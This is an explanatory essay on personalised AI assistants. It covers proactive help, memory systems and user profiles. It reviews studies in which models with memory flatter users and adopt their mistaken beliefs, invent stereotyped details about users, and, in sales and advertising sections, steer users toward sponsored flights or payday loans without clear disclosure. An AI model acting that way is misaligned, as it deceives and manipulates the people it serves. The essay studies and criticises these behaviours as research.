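Horvitz's rule offers only two choices, to interrupt now or to stay silent, but an assistant can also prepare something and wait for a better moment to mention it. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system that works between a user's messages. It predicts what the user may need next, looks up the information, and then either sends it at once, saves it for a later answer or stores it silently.

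Suppose Ana books a flight to Marrakesh. ProAct might predict that she will ask about entry rules and transport from the airport. It rates each prediction on how relevant it is to her, how much information is missing, how much research would add and how timely it is, then averages the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. If the score is at least 60, it does the research. It can then include the entry rules the next time she asks about the trip. A wrong prediction wastes some computing time but doesn't take any of her attention.

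Hu and colleagues tested ProAct in 200 invented conversations. It covered everything the user needed in an average of 6.9 turns, compared with 8.1 for an assistant that only responded. A version that did background research without predicting the user's needs took 8.0 turns, so research helped little without a good prediction to guide it. ProAct used about 112,000 extra tokens per conversation. With more searches, it anticipated more needs, but the number of turns didn't keep falling.

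The savings would probably be smaller with real people. Hu and colleagues designed the conversations so that many questions followed predictably from earlier ones, and the simulated user skipped any question that ProAct had already answered. Even then, ProAct anticipated only 703 of the 1,572 predictable needs. They also warn that prepared material can distract from the answer the user asked for, and recommend user controls and rate limits for real products.

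Waiting also works only if the information will still be useful later. Entry rules for Morocco will probably be the same when Ana next opens the assistant, but the cheap fare to Lisbon may be gone by evening. For an offer like that, the assistant still has to estimate whether she would want to be interrupted.

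## When the assistant uses what it knows too much

Even when Ana starts the conversation, the assistant has to decide how much of what it knows about her to use in its answer. Over-personalisation means using that knowledge when it makes the answer worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | The answer includes personal details that the question didn't call for | Ana asks how to get coffee out of a shirt, and the assistant adds that it should be dry in time for Lisbon |
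| Repetition | Answers to different questions keep returning to the same details | Ana asks about walking holidays, cookery courses and Christmas markets, and each time the assistant suggests staying with her sister |
| Sycophancy | The assistant agrees or flatters where it should correct | Ana believes that airlines owe her a full refund for any delay, and the assistant drafts the claim |

Irrelevance is hardest to avoid when a question resembles something in the notes. If Ana asks about the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, a search for similar notes will probably find the one about her sister, although the question has nothing to do with Ana or her sister. Sycophancy also includes taking the user's side in every quarrel and confirming things that never happened, such as a hotel recommendation the assistant never gave.

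Hu and colleagues wrote 1,700 test questions for 20 users, and just over half of the questions were about repetition. They tested six language models with four kinds of memory and compared each result with the same model's score without memory. Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. With MemOS, for example, GPT-4o mini's score out of 100 fell from 99.9 to 42.7 on unrelated questions, from 81.0 to 39.2 on questions that contained a factual error, and from 71.9 to 54.7 on questions about repetition. A plain search through the user's history lowered scores less than systems that build a profile of the user.

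The researchers found two likely causes. The memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant to the question. The language models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention here means the weights that set how much each earlier word influences the next one. High attention is consistent with the notes causing bad answers, but doesn't prove that they did.

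Some of these results call for caution. In these experiments, Mem0 answered only 6.1% of the questions in a standard recall test, compared with the 66.9% its developers reported, so it probably wasn't working as intended. The repetition score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers, so any similarity lowers it, even when the answers should be alike, as when a vegetarian asks for five recipes and gets five vegetarian ones.

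*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage, which is how often notes from one area of life distort an answer about another. Newer models differed widely, with rates of 4% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for one version of Qwen3. The median across 18 models was 53%. When the researchers swapped the notes at random between test cases, the rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level. Models are therefore most likely to misuse a note that is loosely related to the question.

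### How a corrected mistake comes back

Irrelevant details are annoying, but Ana can see them. She is less likely to notice when the assistant agrees with her because of something she told it last month. Mem0 mainly records what the user claims, so it can store her mistake without the assistant's correction.

Bensal and colleagues measured the consequences with a benchmark called MIST. For each of 598 questions, one language model played a user with a mistaken belief, and another played an assistant that politely corrected it, but the user didn't give in. A memory system turned the conversation into notes, and the model under test then answered the original question with those notes in its prompt. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the user's mistaken answer, counting only questions that it answers correctly without any context.

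Each moral question offers a choice of two actions and comes from a collection of dilemmas where reviewers largely agreed on the right action. The table shows the sycophancy rates.

| Model and subject | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, moral | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, moral | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, moral | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
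| GPT-5.2, science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.2 rarely sided with the user when its prompt included the full conversation, which contained the correction. With Mem0's notes instead, it sided with the user about seven times as often and got only 55.7% of the moral questions right, when guessing would give 50%.

The effect on science and medicine was much smaller, probably because GPT-5.2 could already answer most of those questions correctly without relying on the user's belief. On a moral question, the model may have treated the note as a guide to what this user would want to do. In support of this reading, the rate with Mem0 fell from about 41% to 26.5% when the researchers told the model that notes may contain opinions and that it should judge as a neutral observer.

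The missing correction is only one cause. Bensal and colleagues also put the whole conversation in the prompt but introduced it as remembered information. The rate on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% when they introduced the same text neutrally. Models seem to defer to text more when the prompt presents it as a memory of the user.

The rate depended heavily on what the user said at the end of the conversation. In one version of the test, the assistant firmly told the user they were wrong. If the user held on to the belief, the rate with Mem0 was 42.1%, almost the same as when the assistant had agreed (43.7%). If the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. If Ana had replied "You're right, I do need a passport for Morocco", Mem0 would probably have recorded it, because the correction would have been in her own words.

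Notes also improved answers when the user was right and the model was wrong. The researchers had the user state the correct view, then looked at questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong without help. Across the memory systems and the full conversation, the model switched to the right answer 72–87% of the time on moral questions and 38–43% on science. The moral figure rests on only about ten questions, because GPT-5.2 got nearly all the others right unaided. Still, the results suggest that memory makes a model follow the user whether the user is right or wrong.

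### Why other studies find smaller or larger effects

A user model can make an assistant agree with the user more, even if the model contains nothing about the point in dispute. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study by Meta researchers, tested this with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages, each designed to draw the assistant into agreeing with a particular invented person. The researchers counted agreement as a failure only where the person's claim called for correction or qualification, since it isn't sycophantic to agree with someone who is right.

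Researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Every model's rate went up, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to extra text. The effect shrank to 3.87 points when 32,000 tokens of maths, science and programming separated the user's profile from the message.

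In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 38 American students who took their everyday questions to the researchers' chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten conflicts from a Reddit forum, whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

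Without any context, the models' rates already ranged from 30% to 73%. Adding a memory profile written from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT-5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either. Llama 4 Scout's rate didn't change significantly with the profiles but rose by 25 points with the conversations. It rose by 15 points even when the researchers gave the model conversations that contained nothing about the student.

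Only the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user, which fits Bensal and colleagues' finding about text introduced as a memory. If they are right, a company could change how much its assistant flatters people by rewriting a few lines of the prompt.

The effects range from almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus on SycoDrift to a rise of more than 50 points for Kimi K2.5 on MIST's moral questions, partly because the experiments gave the models different kinds of information. MIST's notes include the user's opinion on the question the model has to answer, while a SycoDrift profile only describes the person. The note "Ana thinks passports are unnecessary for Morocco" is likely to influence an answer about passports more than a note that she likes to feel in control of her plans.

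The scoring differs too. In Jain and colleagues' test, answers were limited to 75 words and passed if they included a single critical remark. A slightly warmer answer could leave out that remark and fail. The models' baseline rates also vary widely. On SycoDrift, one model agreed inappropriately 0.18% of the time without a profile and another 47.88%, so an average increase of 7 points doesn't describe either well.

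PersistBench has the most alarming figure, a median sycophancy rate of 97.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues had software search for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also gave each model three attempts and counted the case as a failure if any one of the answers was sycophantic. If f is the chance that a single answer fails, and this chance is the same for every question, then

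P(at least one failure in three) = 1 − (1 − f)³

A result of 97.8% corresponds to an f of 72% for single answers. The true rate would be higher if some questions are harder than others, so the scoring rule explains only part of the result. The choice of cases probably explains more. Pulipaka and colleagues think their sycophancy cases are close to real use, but they chose the cases because models fail them, so the collection can't show how often ordinary users encounter such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their own test is a stress test, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in deployed assistants.

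### Stereotypes and invented details

The notes in these tests came from something the user had said or done, but assistants also fill gaps with guesses based on the kind of person the user seems to be. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, usually a job and one or two hobbies. The models then did six tasks, including choosing a birthday present, planning a weekend and describing the person's home.

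Another language model checked each claim about the person against the three facts. On average, 41.6% of the claims had no support: 10.5% of all claims were stereotypes, such as the idea that a software engineer must live in a modern, functional flat, and 31.1% were inventions with no basis. Even for the best model, 35.1% of claims had no support. In a sample of 400, a human checker agreed with the language model 95% of the time on whether a claim had support.

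The tasks account for some of this. Nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without making things up, and 57.8% of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27.0% for the birthday present. But when the researchers asked the models what they could infer from the facts, the checker rejected only 0.7–4.6% of their answers. The models could evidently distinguish reasonable inferences from guesses, but didn't limit themselves to reasonable inferences when writing for the user.

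If Ana's assistant knows only that she works for a large company and travels a lot, it might recommend business hotels with gyms because they suit a typical business traveller. Assistants seem to guess more about people who fit a familiar type. In the experiment, the unsupported share was higher for invented people who fitted a stereotype (44.8%) than for those who defied one (37.0%), and this held for all 12 models.

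Such guesses do more harm if the assistant saves them. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. Later contradictions from the person never led a model to withdraw an inference. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot covered only two invented people, and the researchers instructed the models to retain earlier attributes, so profiles may grow more slowly in real products.

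### How a profile confirms itself

An assistant that acts on a wrong guess can also create evidence that seems to confirm it. In the earlier example, the assistant hides direct flights from Ana, then takes her cheap bookings as a sign that she is short of money. A short calculation shows how strong this feedback loop can be.

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that she is. It assumes that if she is short of money, she will choose a cheap connection over a direct flight 80% of the time, and that otherwise she will do so 50% of the time. Each cheap booking then multiplies the odds by

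0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6

After ten cheap bookings, the odds are 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. This would be sound if Ana had seen a direct flight each time. But if the assistant showed her only cheap connections, she would have booked one whatever her finances. Her bookings are then no evidence about her finances, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the odds should still be even after ten bookings.

Milder filtering can cause the same problem more slowly. Say Ana has no preference, so her bookings reflect the mix of flights on her screen. By chance, six of her first ten bookings were cheap connections, and the assistant estimates her taste for them at 60%. The table shows how this estimate changes under four ways of filling the list.

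| Cheap connections in the list | Estimate after 10 more bookings | Estimate after 30 more |
|---|---|---|
| Always half | 55% | 52.5% |
| The same share as the current estimate | 60% | 60% |
| Always four in five | 70% | 75% |
| All | 80% | 90% |

Only the even list moves the estimate towards the truth. Matching the list to the estimate preserves the original error indefinitely, even though it looks fair. To avoid this, the assistant can record what it showed as well as what Ana picked, and include some flights that it doesn't expect her to choose, though these will take a few places from flights she is more likely to want.

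There is little direct evidence of how strong this loop is in language-model assistants. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes it as a cycle of observing, personalising, influencing and updating. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis rather than a measured effect, that the cycle may be tighter in a chat than on social media, because people tell an assistant why they disliked a suggestion and mention their relationships and fears.

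*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) measured one pass through the loop. The researchers gave an AI agent a description of a real person and asked which of two Facebook pages that person would rather follow. It made 50 choices for each of 1,000 people. The pages it chose were spread 0.31 standard deviations less evenly across topics than the pages those people had actually followed. On a second measure, based on the psychological profiles of each page's followers, the gap was only 0.09. An agent that chooses for Ana might therefore narrow her options somewhat from the start, but the experiment didn't feed the choices back into the profile to see whether the narrowing grew.

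*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) does repeat the cycle, for recommender systems. Language models play users who pick from the recommended items, and the users' profiles change as they pick. Such a simulation can show how the loop might develop, but how easily a simulated user's tastes shift depends on the software. Measuring the loop properly would require following real users for months and giving some of them lists that ignore their profiles.

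### What the fixes cost

Deleting false notes would help but wouldn't be enough. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a model only accurate, relevant notes, and its accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. The percentages match a test of just 75 questions, in which 14 correct answers became wrong, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But in all 14 cases, the model switched to the answer the note favoured.

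The same note can improve one part of an answer and distort another. Ana flies every few weeks, so the assistant doesn't need to explain online check-in to her, but it shouldn't accept what she says about visa rules just because she flies often. A fix therefore has to limit what each note can influence without discarding the note, and researchers have tried this at several points between the conversation and the answer.

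Bensal and colleagues changed what the system stores. In their most successful version, a language model wrote a prose summary of each conversation instead of separate notes, and the summary included what the assistant had said. Pulipaka and colleagues limited what the system retrieves by passing on only notes whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept all the notes but sorted them under headings such as health, work and family.

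Ning and colleagues' own system, MemAdapter, works on the notes after retrieval. For each note, a language model first lists different tasks in which the note might come up and what the note could justify in each. The model then determines what the note may influence in the current answer. Finally, it writes the answer and checks that each part is based on a suitable source. The table compares these methods with the simple warning that notes may be opinions.

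| Method | Effect on the problem | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Sycophancy on moral questions falls from 41% to 26.5% | Recall falls from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Summaries instead of notes | Sycophancy on moral questions falls from 41% to 12.8% | Recall doesn't fall |
| Strict similarity threshold | Sycophancy falls from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful notes rise from 20% to 97% |
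| Notes sorted by area of life | Leakage falls by 8.8 percentage points, but sycophancy stays near 95% | Failures to use helpful notes fall from 23.3% to 20.7% |
| MemAdapter | Sycophancy falls by 21 to 31 points | Ranges from 9 points worse to 3 points better |

The strict threshold is hardly a fix, since an assistant that ignores helpful notes 97% of the time is little better than one with no memory. Sorting the notes has almost no downside and reduces leakage, but it does little about sycophancy, probably because a question about money still brings up the user's mistaken belief about money, which is filed under that heading.

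Summaries have the best results in the table, but the test favoured them because each sycophancy question depended on one short conversation. The summaries couldn't replace old information, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as histories grow and start to contain contradictions, and don't recommend them as a replacement for notes in real products. They also tried making Mem0 record the assistant's messages, which cut the rate to 20.3%, but Mem0 then often stored the assistant's corrections as if they were the user's own opinions.

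MemAdapter reduced sycophancy in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on PersistBench, but the failure rate remained above 50%. Its effect on useful memory was tested on a different benchmark with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, and depended on which memory system supplied the notes. With one of the five systems, correct use of personal information fell from 79.7% to 70.7%. The method also takes three rounds of processing for each answer, which would make an assistant slower and more expensive to run.

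Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested five methods for filtering or condensing notes before the model answers. The more effective methods improved scores on over-personalisation by up to 20.0% but lowered recall by up to 8.5%. The others left recall roughly unchanged and improved the scores by no more than 6.7%.

These methods mostly address notes about things the user really said. For stereotypes and invented details, Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each profile entry as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence or generated without evidence, and treating the last kind as guesses. They didn't test this recommendation, but they did test whether models can check their own claims. A model's count of its own unsupported claims was a poor guide to how many it made. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while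 the independent checker flagged 48.7% of them, the highest share for any model.

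## When a prediction is used to steer the user

Better user models should prevent many of the mistakes described so far. An assistant that knows about the cap on Ana's expenses won't conclude that she is short of money. But accurate predictions also make her easier to influence, so this problem grows as the user model improves. The argument has four premises:

1. To help Ana well, an assistant has to predict how she in particular will respond to what it does.
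2. The same predictions show which offer, wording or moment is most likely to move her.
3. Helping her and steering her therefore differ only in the goal that the predictions serve.
4. Ana can't see that goal.

If all four are true, each improvement to the user model helps the assistant benefit Ana when that is its goal, but also makes it more effective against her when it has a different goal.

### The same prediction with two goals

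An assistant with several possible offers can give each one a score:

score(offer) = Σ P(response | offer, Ana) × value(response)

The choice model supplies P, the probability of each response Ana might give. The operator decides what counts as value. With the same user model and calculation, the highest-scoring offer is the one that helps Ana most if value means benefit to her, or the one that earns the most from her if value means revenue.

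Suppose Ana needs a hotel in Lisbon, and she values hotel A at 10 and hotel B at 7. An assistant that knows nothing about her and picks at random gives her a value of 8.5 on average. One that knows her taste picks A and gives her 10, so the user model is worth 1.5 to her.

However, hotel B pays the operator a commission of 12, and A pays nothing. If the assistant recommends B at an ordinary time, Ana has a 20% chance of accepting, and otherwise she books A. The choice model also predicts that she takes the first option offered late at night. If the assistant waits until then and lists B first, the chance that she accepts rises to 60%.

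| What the assistant does | Chance that Ana books B | Average value to Ana | Average commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Recommends B at an ordinary time | 20% | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Lists B first late at night | 60% | 8.2 | 7.2 |

Knowing this one habit triples the operator's expected commission, from 2.4 to 7.2, and triples Ana's expected loss, from 0.6 to 1.8. The operator could care about Ana and still push hotel B. Suppose it scores each booking by adding Ana's value to the commission multiplied by a weight, w. Hotel A scores 10 and hotel B scores 7 + 12w, so B scores higher whenever w is above 0.25. An operator that cared three times as much about Ana's benefit as about its own revenue (w = 1/3) would still push B.

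The premise that only the goal differs is the easiest to dispute. In this example, the assistant needed to know only Ana's taste to help her, but it relied on her habit to steer her. An operator could keep a record of her taste and delete what it had learned about late nights. An honest assistant would still give her hotel A, and a dishonest one would leave her 0.6 worse off instead of 1.8.

That would be an improvement, but as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies, behaviour alone doesn't separate tastes from bad habits. Knowing about the habit also lets an assistant help Ana, for example by holding a fare until the morning. And an assistant can use her tastes to steer her too. If Ana cares about quiet, it can describe hotel B's quiet courtyard and leave out the long walk to the metro.

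The premise that Ana can't see the goal is harder to dispute. At midnight, she sees one hotel and a button to book it. An assistant designed only to save her time would show her hotel A in the same way.

Fear of losing customers might still restrain the operator, but only if their future custom is worth enough. Suppose Ana notices one steered offer in ten and leaves for good when she does. Each steered offer earns 7.2 on average, so steering her is profitable unless her future custom is worth more than 72, or six full commissions. Most people may not notice at all. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that most shoppers failed to notice when chatbots promoted sponsored books to them.

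### What counts as manipulation

The late-night offer of hotel B looks like manipulation, but harder cases require a definition. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The hotel offer fits every part of this definition because the operator means to change Ana's booking, hides why the offer came at midnight, and takes advantage of her tiredness.

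Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for an account of manipulation that also covers systems whose designers never intended it. They describe four axes on which definitions differ (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) without settling on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its score in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and looking for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the score. In the hotel example, the order of the list affects what Ana books, which affects the commission. Such a path shows only that influencing the person would raise the score, and a badly trained system might never discover this.

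Intent is harder to define for software. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends to influence someone if we can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning towards an objective. This definition applies whether or not the system has a mind, and it leaves designers responsible for what they build. One test is to change the circumstances and see if the behaviour changes to match. If Ana started comparing hotels carefully at night but rushing at lunchtime, an assistant that was exploiting her haste would move its offer of hotel B to lunchtime, while one that had picked midnight by chance wouldn't.

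Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation probably requires it, since influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't.

Influence harms a person if they would have been better off without it. For the hotel, the comparison is easy because Ana would otherwise have booked A. It is much harder for beliefs and tastes, which change anyway. Someone has to decide what a user's opinions would have become without the assistant, and whether the difference is bad.

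The table applies both accounts to the hotel offer and three harder cases.

| Case | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | The four axes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant lists hotel B first at midnight to earn a commission | Manipulation | High on all four |
| Ana asks for help keeping to a budget, and the assistant lists the cheapest flights first when she is tired | Manipulation if it hides the method from her | Incentive and intent, probably no harm, covertness depends on what it told her |
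| Hotel B pays for an advertisement, and the assistant labels it as one | Not manipulation, unless the assistant secretly times it for when she is tired | Incentive and intent, low covertness, some possible harm |
| At 11 p.m., the assistant truthfully tells Ana that free cancellation ends at midnight | Not manipulation, unless the assistant is using the deadline to rush her | Depends on why it chose that message and that moment |

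The budget case is difficult because Ana chose the goal but may not know the method. Carroll and colleagues accept that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths. A maths tutor has to change what its students believe, so it would be too broad to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the hidden use of Ana's tiredness would still be manipulation, even though it serves her. The assistant could avoid the problem by telling her once that it lists cheap flights first at night to protect her budget.

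If manipulation has to be harmful, the hidden nudge towards her budget doesn't count. Without that requirement, some manipulation is beneficial, such as changing the default on organ-donor forms to get more people to register. Carroll and colleagues note that even a beneficial nudge can harm people's autonomy, because it bypasses their own deliberation.

A label on an advertisement shows Ana that hotel B has paid, but not that the assistant chose the hour because she compares options less carefully when she is tired. An advertisement can therefore be clearly labeled and still influence people in a way they don't see. If that makes it manipulative, then so are many ordinary advertisements, since advertisers rarely explain how they try to influence people.

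The cancellation reminder is true, but a true message can still steer the user. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a person off a plane by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. Similarly, an assistant could tell Ana about a real train strike to get her to book a flight, without mentioning that the strike ends before she travels. The reminder is helpful if the assistant would have sent it whichever hotel she had booked. If it sends such reminders only when another hotel pays a higher commission, it is steering her.

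An assistant can also steer users by leaving options out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine that hides some results for its own purposes has coercive power over the people who rely on it. This example doesn't fit well with their distinction between coercion and manipulation, because people usually don't know which results are missing. For Ana, a list without hotel A would be closer to manipulation, since she would think she was choosing freely.

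Under both accounts, the answer depends on what the assistant would have done in other conditions, and Ana can't learn that from a single message. A researcher with many test accounts could keep Ana's details and the hotels the same, switch the commission from B to A, and see whether the recommendation switches too. If it does, the commission is influencing the advice, whatever the operator says about its intentions.

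### What Ana would lose without a detailed user model

Detailed user models are easy to misuse, but Gârbacea argues that assistants should still learn about their users in detail. A patient who struggles with medical language needs a different explanation than a doctor does, and financial advice depends on how much risk a person can bear. An assistant trained on average preferences serves some people badly in several ways at once, for example those who want more formality, detail and caution than most users. Because the training data comes mainly from English-speaking, Western and educated people, everyone else has more to gain from personalisation.

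Gârbacea also argues that personalisation respects people's autonomy, since the alternative is to impose the majority's norms on them. An assistant without a user model still has to choose how blunt or cautious to be, and it will base that choice on someone else's preferences.

The hotel example supports this view. With a detailed user model, Ana gets 10 when the assistant is honest and 8.2 when it steers her at night. If it steers her on a share s of her trips, she gets 10 − 1.8s on average, which is more than the 8.5 she gets from an uninformed assistant as long as s is below 5/6. So she would benefit from the detailed model even if the assistant steered her on most of her trips.

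This result depends on the invented numbers, especially the small gap between the hotels. If hotel B were worth only 1 to Ana, she would get 5.5 on average from an uninformed assistant and 4.6 from one that always steered her at night. The informed assistant would still be better for her overall unless it steered her more than five times in six, because the gap doesn't affect the break-even share. That share changes with how well she chooses without help. If she would have found hotel A by herself, the user model adds nothing, and any steering leaves her worse off.

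Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could lead to psychological manipulation, but considers the risk manageable if some safety limits apply to all users. Such limits could stop an assistant from recommending a dangerous product to anyone. They would be less useful against commissions, because the only thing wrong with hotel B is that Ana would have preferred A. Catching that requires checking the recommendation against her preferences, which requires a user model.

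### Advertising in ChatGPT and in Meta's assistants

In current products, the operator's commercial goals are most visible in advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reported that ads had reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October 2026) reported that ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

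ChatGPT's ads usually appear below an answer, with a label, for people on the Free and Go plans. More expensive plans have no ads. These include Plus, the cheapest plan with access to OpenAI's Dots agents. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence its answers. Advertisers can't see anyone's chats or memories and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

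But OpenAI does use the user model to choose the ads. With ad personalisation switched on, the advertising system can draw on the current conversation, past chats and memories. If Ana travels every few weeks, the system can take this into account when deciding whether to show her a hotel chain's ad, so the chain doesn't need to know it. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about sensitive topics such as health or politics, and it did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

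Keeping ads out of the answers removes the most worrying possibility, that Ana would mistake a paid recommendation for advice, but the timing of ads can still be a problem. OpenAI selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and outcomes presumably include clicks and sales. If tired people click more, a system that learns from clicks could start showing certain ads late at night without anyone planning it.

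Meta's rules depend on which of its assistants a person uses. Since 16 December 2025, it has used conversations with Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, to decide which ads and recommendations people see, as Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune. According to Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the revised privacy policy covers people's prompts, the answers they receive, the actions they request and their feedback. It also covers what other people tell Meta AI about them, so Ana's sister could add to Ana's profile by asking the chatbot what to cook when Ana visits.

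The policy still allowed this kind of use in August 2026. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported that Meta could use any data shared with it to target ads, including data from business Google accounts. The exception was Incognito Mode in the Meta AI app, which processes chats in an environment that Meta can't access.

Meta (2026) promises that Muse, its personal agent, doesn't share a person's conversations, or any data stored on the virtual computer where it runs, with Meta's ad systems. Muse also carries no advertising. If Ana asks Meta AI on Instagram about hotels in Lisbon, her question can affect the ads she sees, but Meta says it won't if she asks Muse.

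Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta's promise about ads is "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta holds the data and could change the policy. In September, Meta said it would release a version of Muse later in the year with a key held only by the user, which would prevent even Meta from reading the conversations. The promise also covers only ads, not other uses of the data. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta can use the questions people ask its models unless they opt out.

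### Commissions and sponsored recommendations

Meta can also make money from Muse without ads. On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping is already the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase is over $200. Zuckerberg said that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps and expects to earn more from Muse.

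A fee on sales creates a conflict of interest even if no conversation reaches an ad system. How serious the conflict is would depend on the kind of fee. If Meta charged every business the same amount per sale, it would have no reason to prefer one paying hotel to another, but it would still gain if Ana booked a stay instead of staying at home. With a 5% fee, it would also gain if she spent more, since it would earn €15 from a €300 stay and €10 from a €200 stay. If only some hotels paid, it would gain by leaving the others out.

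Such a fee could also affect unasked suggestions. One sample message in Meta's promotional picture for Muse is "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" This is helpful to a parent who would have forgotten, but it is also an offer to buy something, sent at a moment the software chose. Muse asks for approval before it buys anything, which protects people from unwanted purchases but not from a poor choice of what to offer them.

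A commission doesn't have to harm the user. In the hotel example, the operator could give Ana 4 of its 12 commission if she books hotel B. B would then be worth 11 to her, more than A's 10, and the operator would keep 8, more than the 7.2 it earns on average from steering her. The operator would have to tell her about the rebate, and it would no longer have a reason to wait until she is tired. Steering can earn more than a rebate when the hotels differ more in value to her. If B were worth only 1 to Ana, the rebate would have to exceed 9, leaving the operator with less than 3.

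Whether an assistant puts the operator's commission first depends partly on the language model. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated a study by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. They told each model that it was a booking assistant for a site that had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the options were a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500–700 at similar times.

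Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, and its older GPT-3.5 Turbo 61%. In another test, the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline. GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored flight in 79% of cases, and in 71% of those it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The models could also do more serious harm than selling an overpriced ticket. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to promote payday lenders, both did so in all 200 replies to a user in financial distress. The other ten models did so in 95.8% of cases. An assistant that inferred from users' bookings that they were short of money could use that inference to choose whom to target with these loans.

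These experiments measure how models, mostly small or old ones, respond to a commercial instruction. They don't show that any real travel site gives its assistant such an instruction. The measured rates also depend on technical details. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave the model that judged the answers too little room to finish its reasoning, and they measured a rate of 4.7%, compared with the roughly 65% implied by the original study. Still, the assistants had almost no information about the user except signs of whether they were rich or poor, so removing the user model wouldn't remove this kind of steering.

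*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way for travel companies to measure steering in their own assistants. One language model is told that the company earns a commission and writes a sales message. A second model plays the traveller and reads either this message or a plain factual description of the same trip. It rates how well the trip seems to fit and how trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seems. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the trip's price and its real value to the traveller to determine whether the traveller accepts. The formula limits the message's influence in proportion to the traveller's budget.

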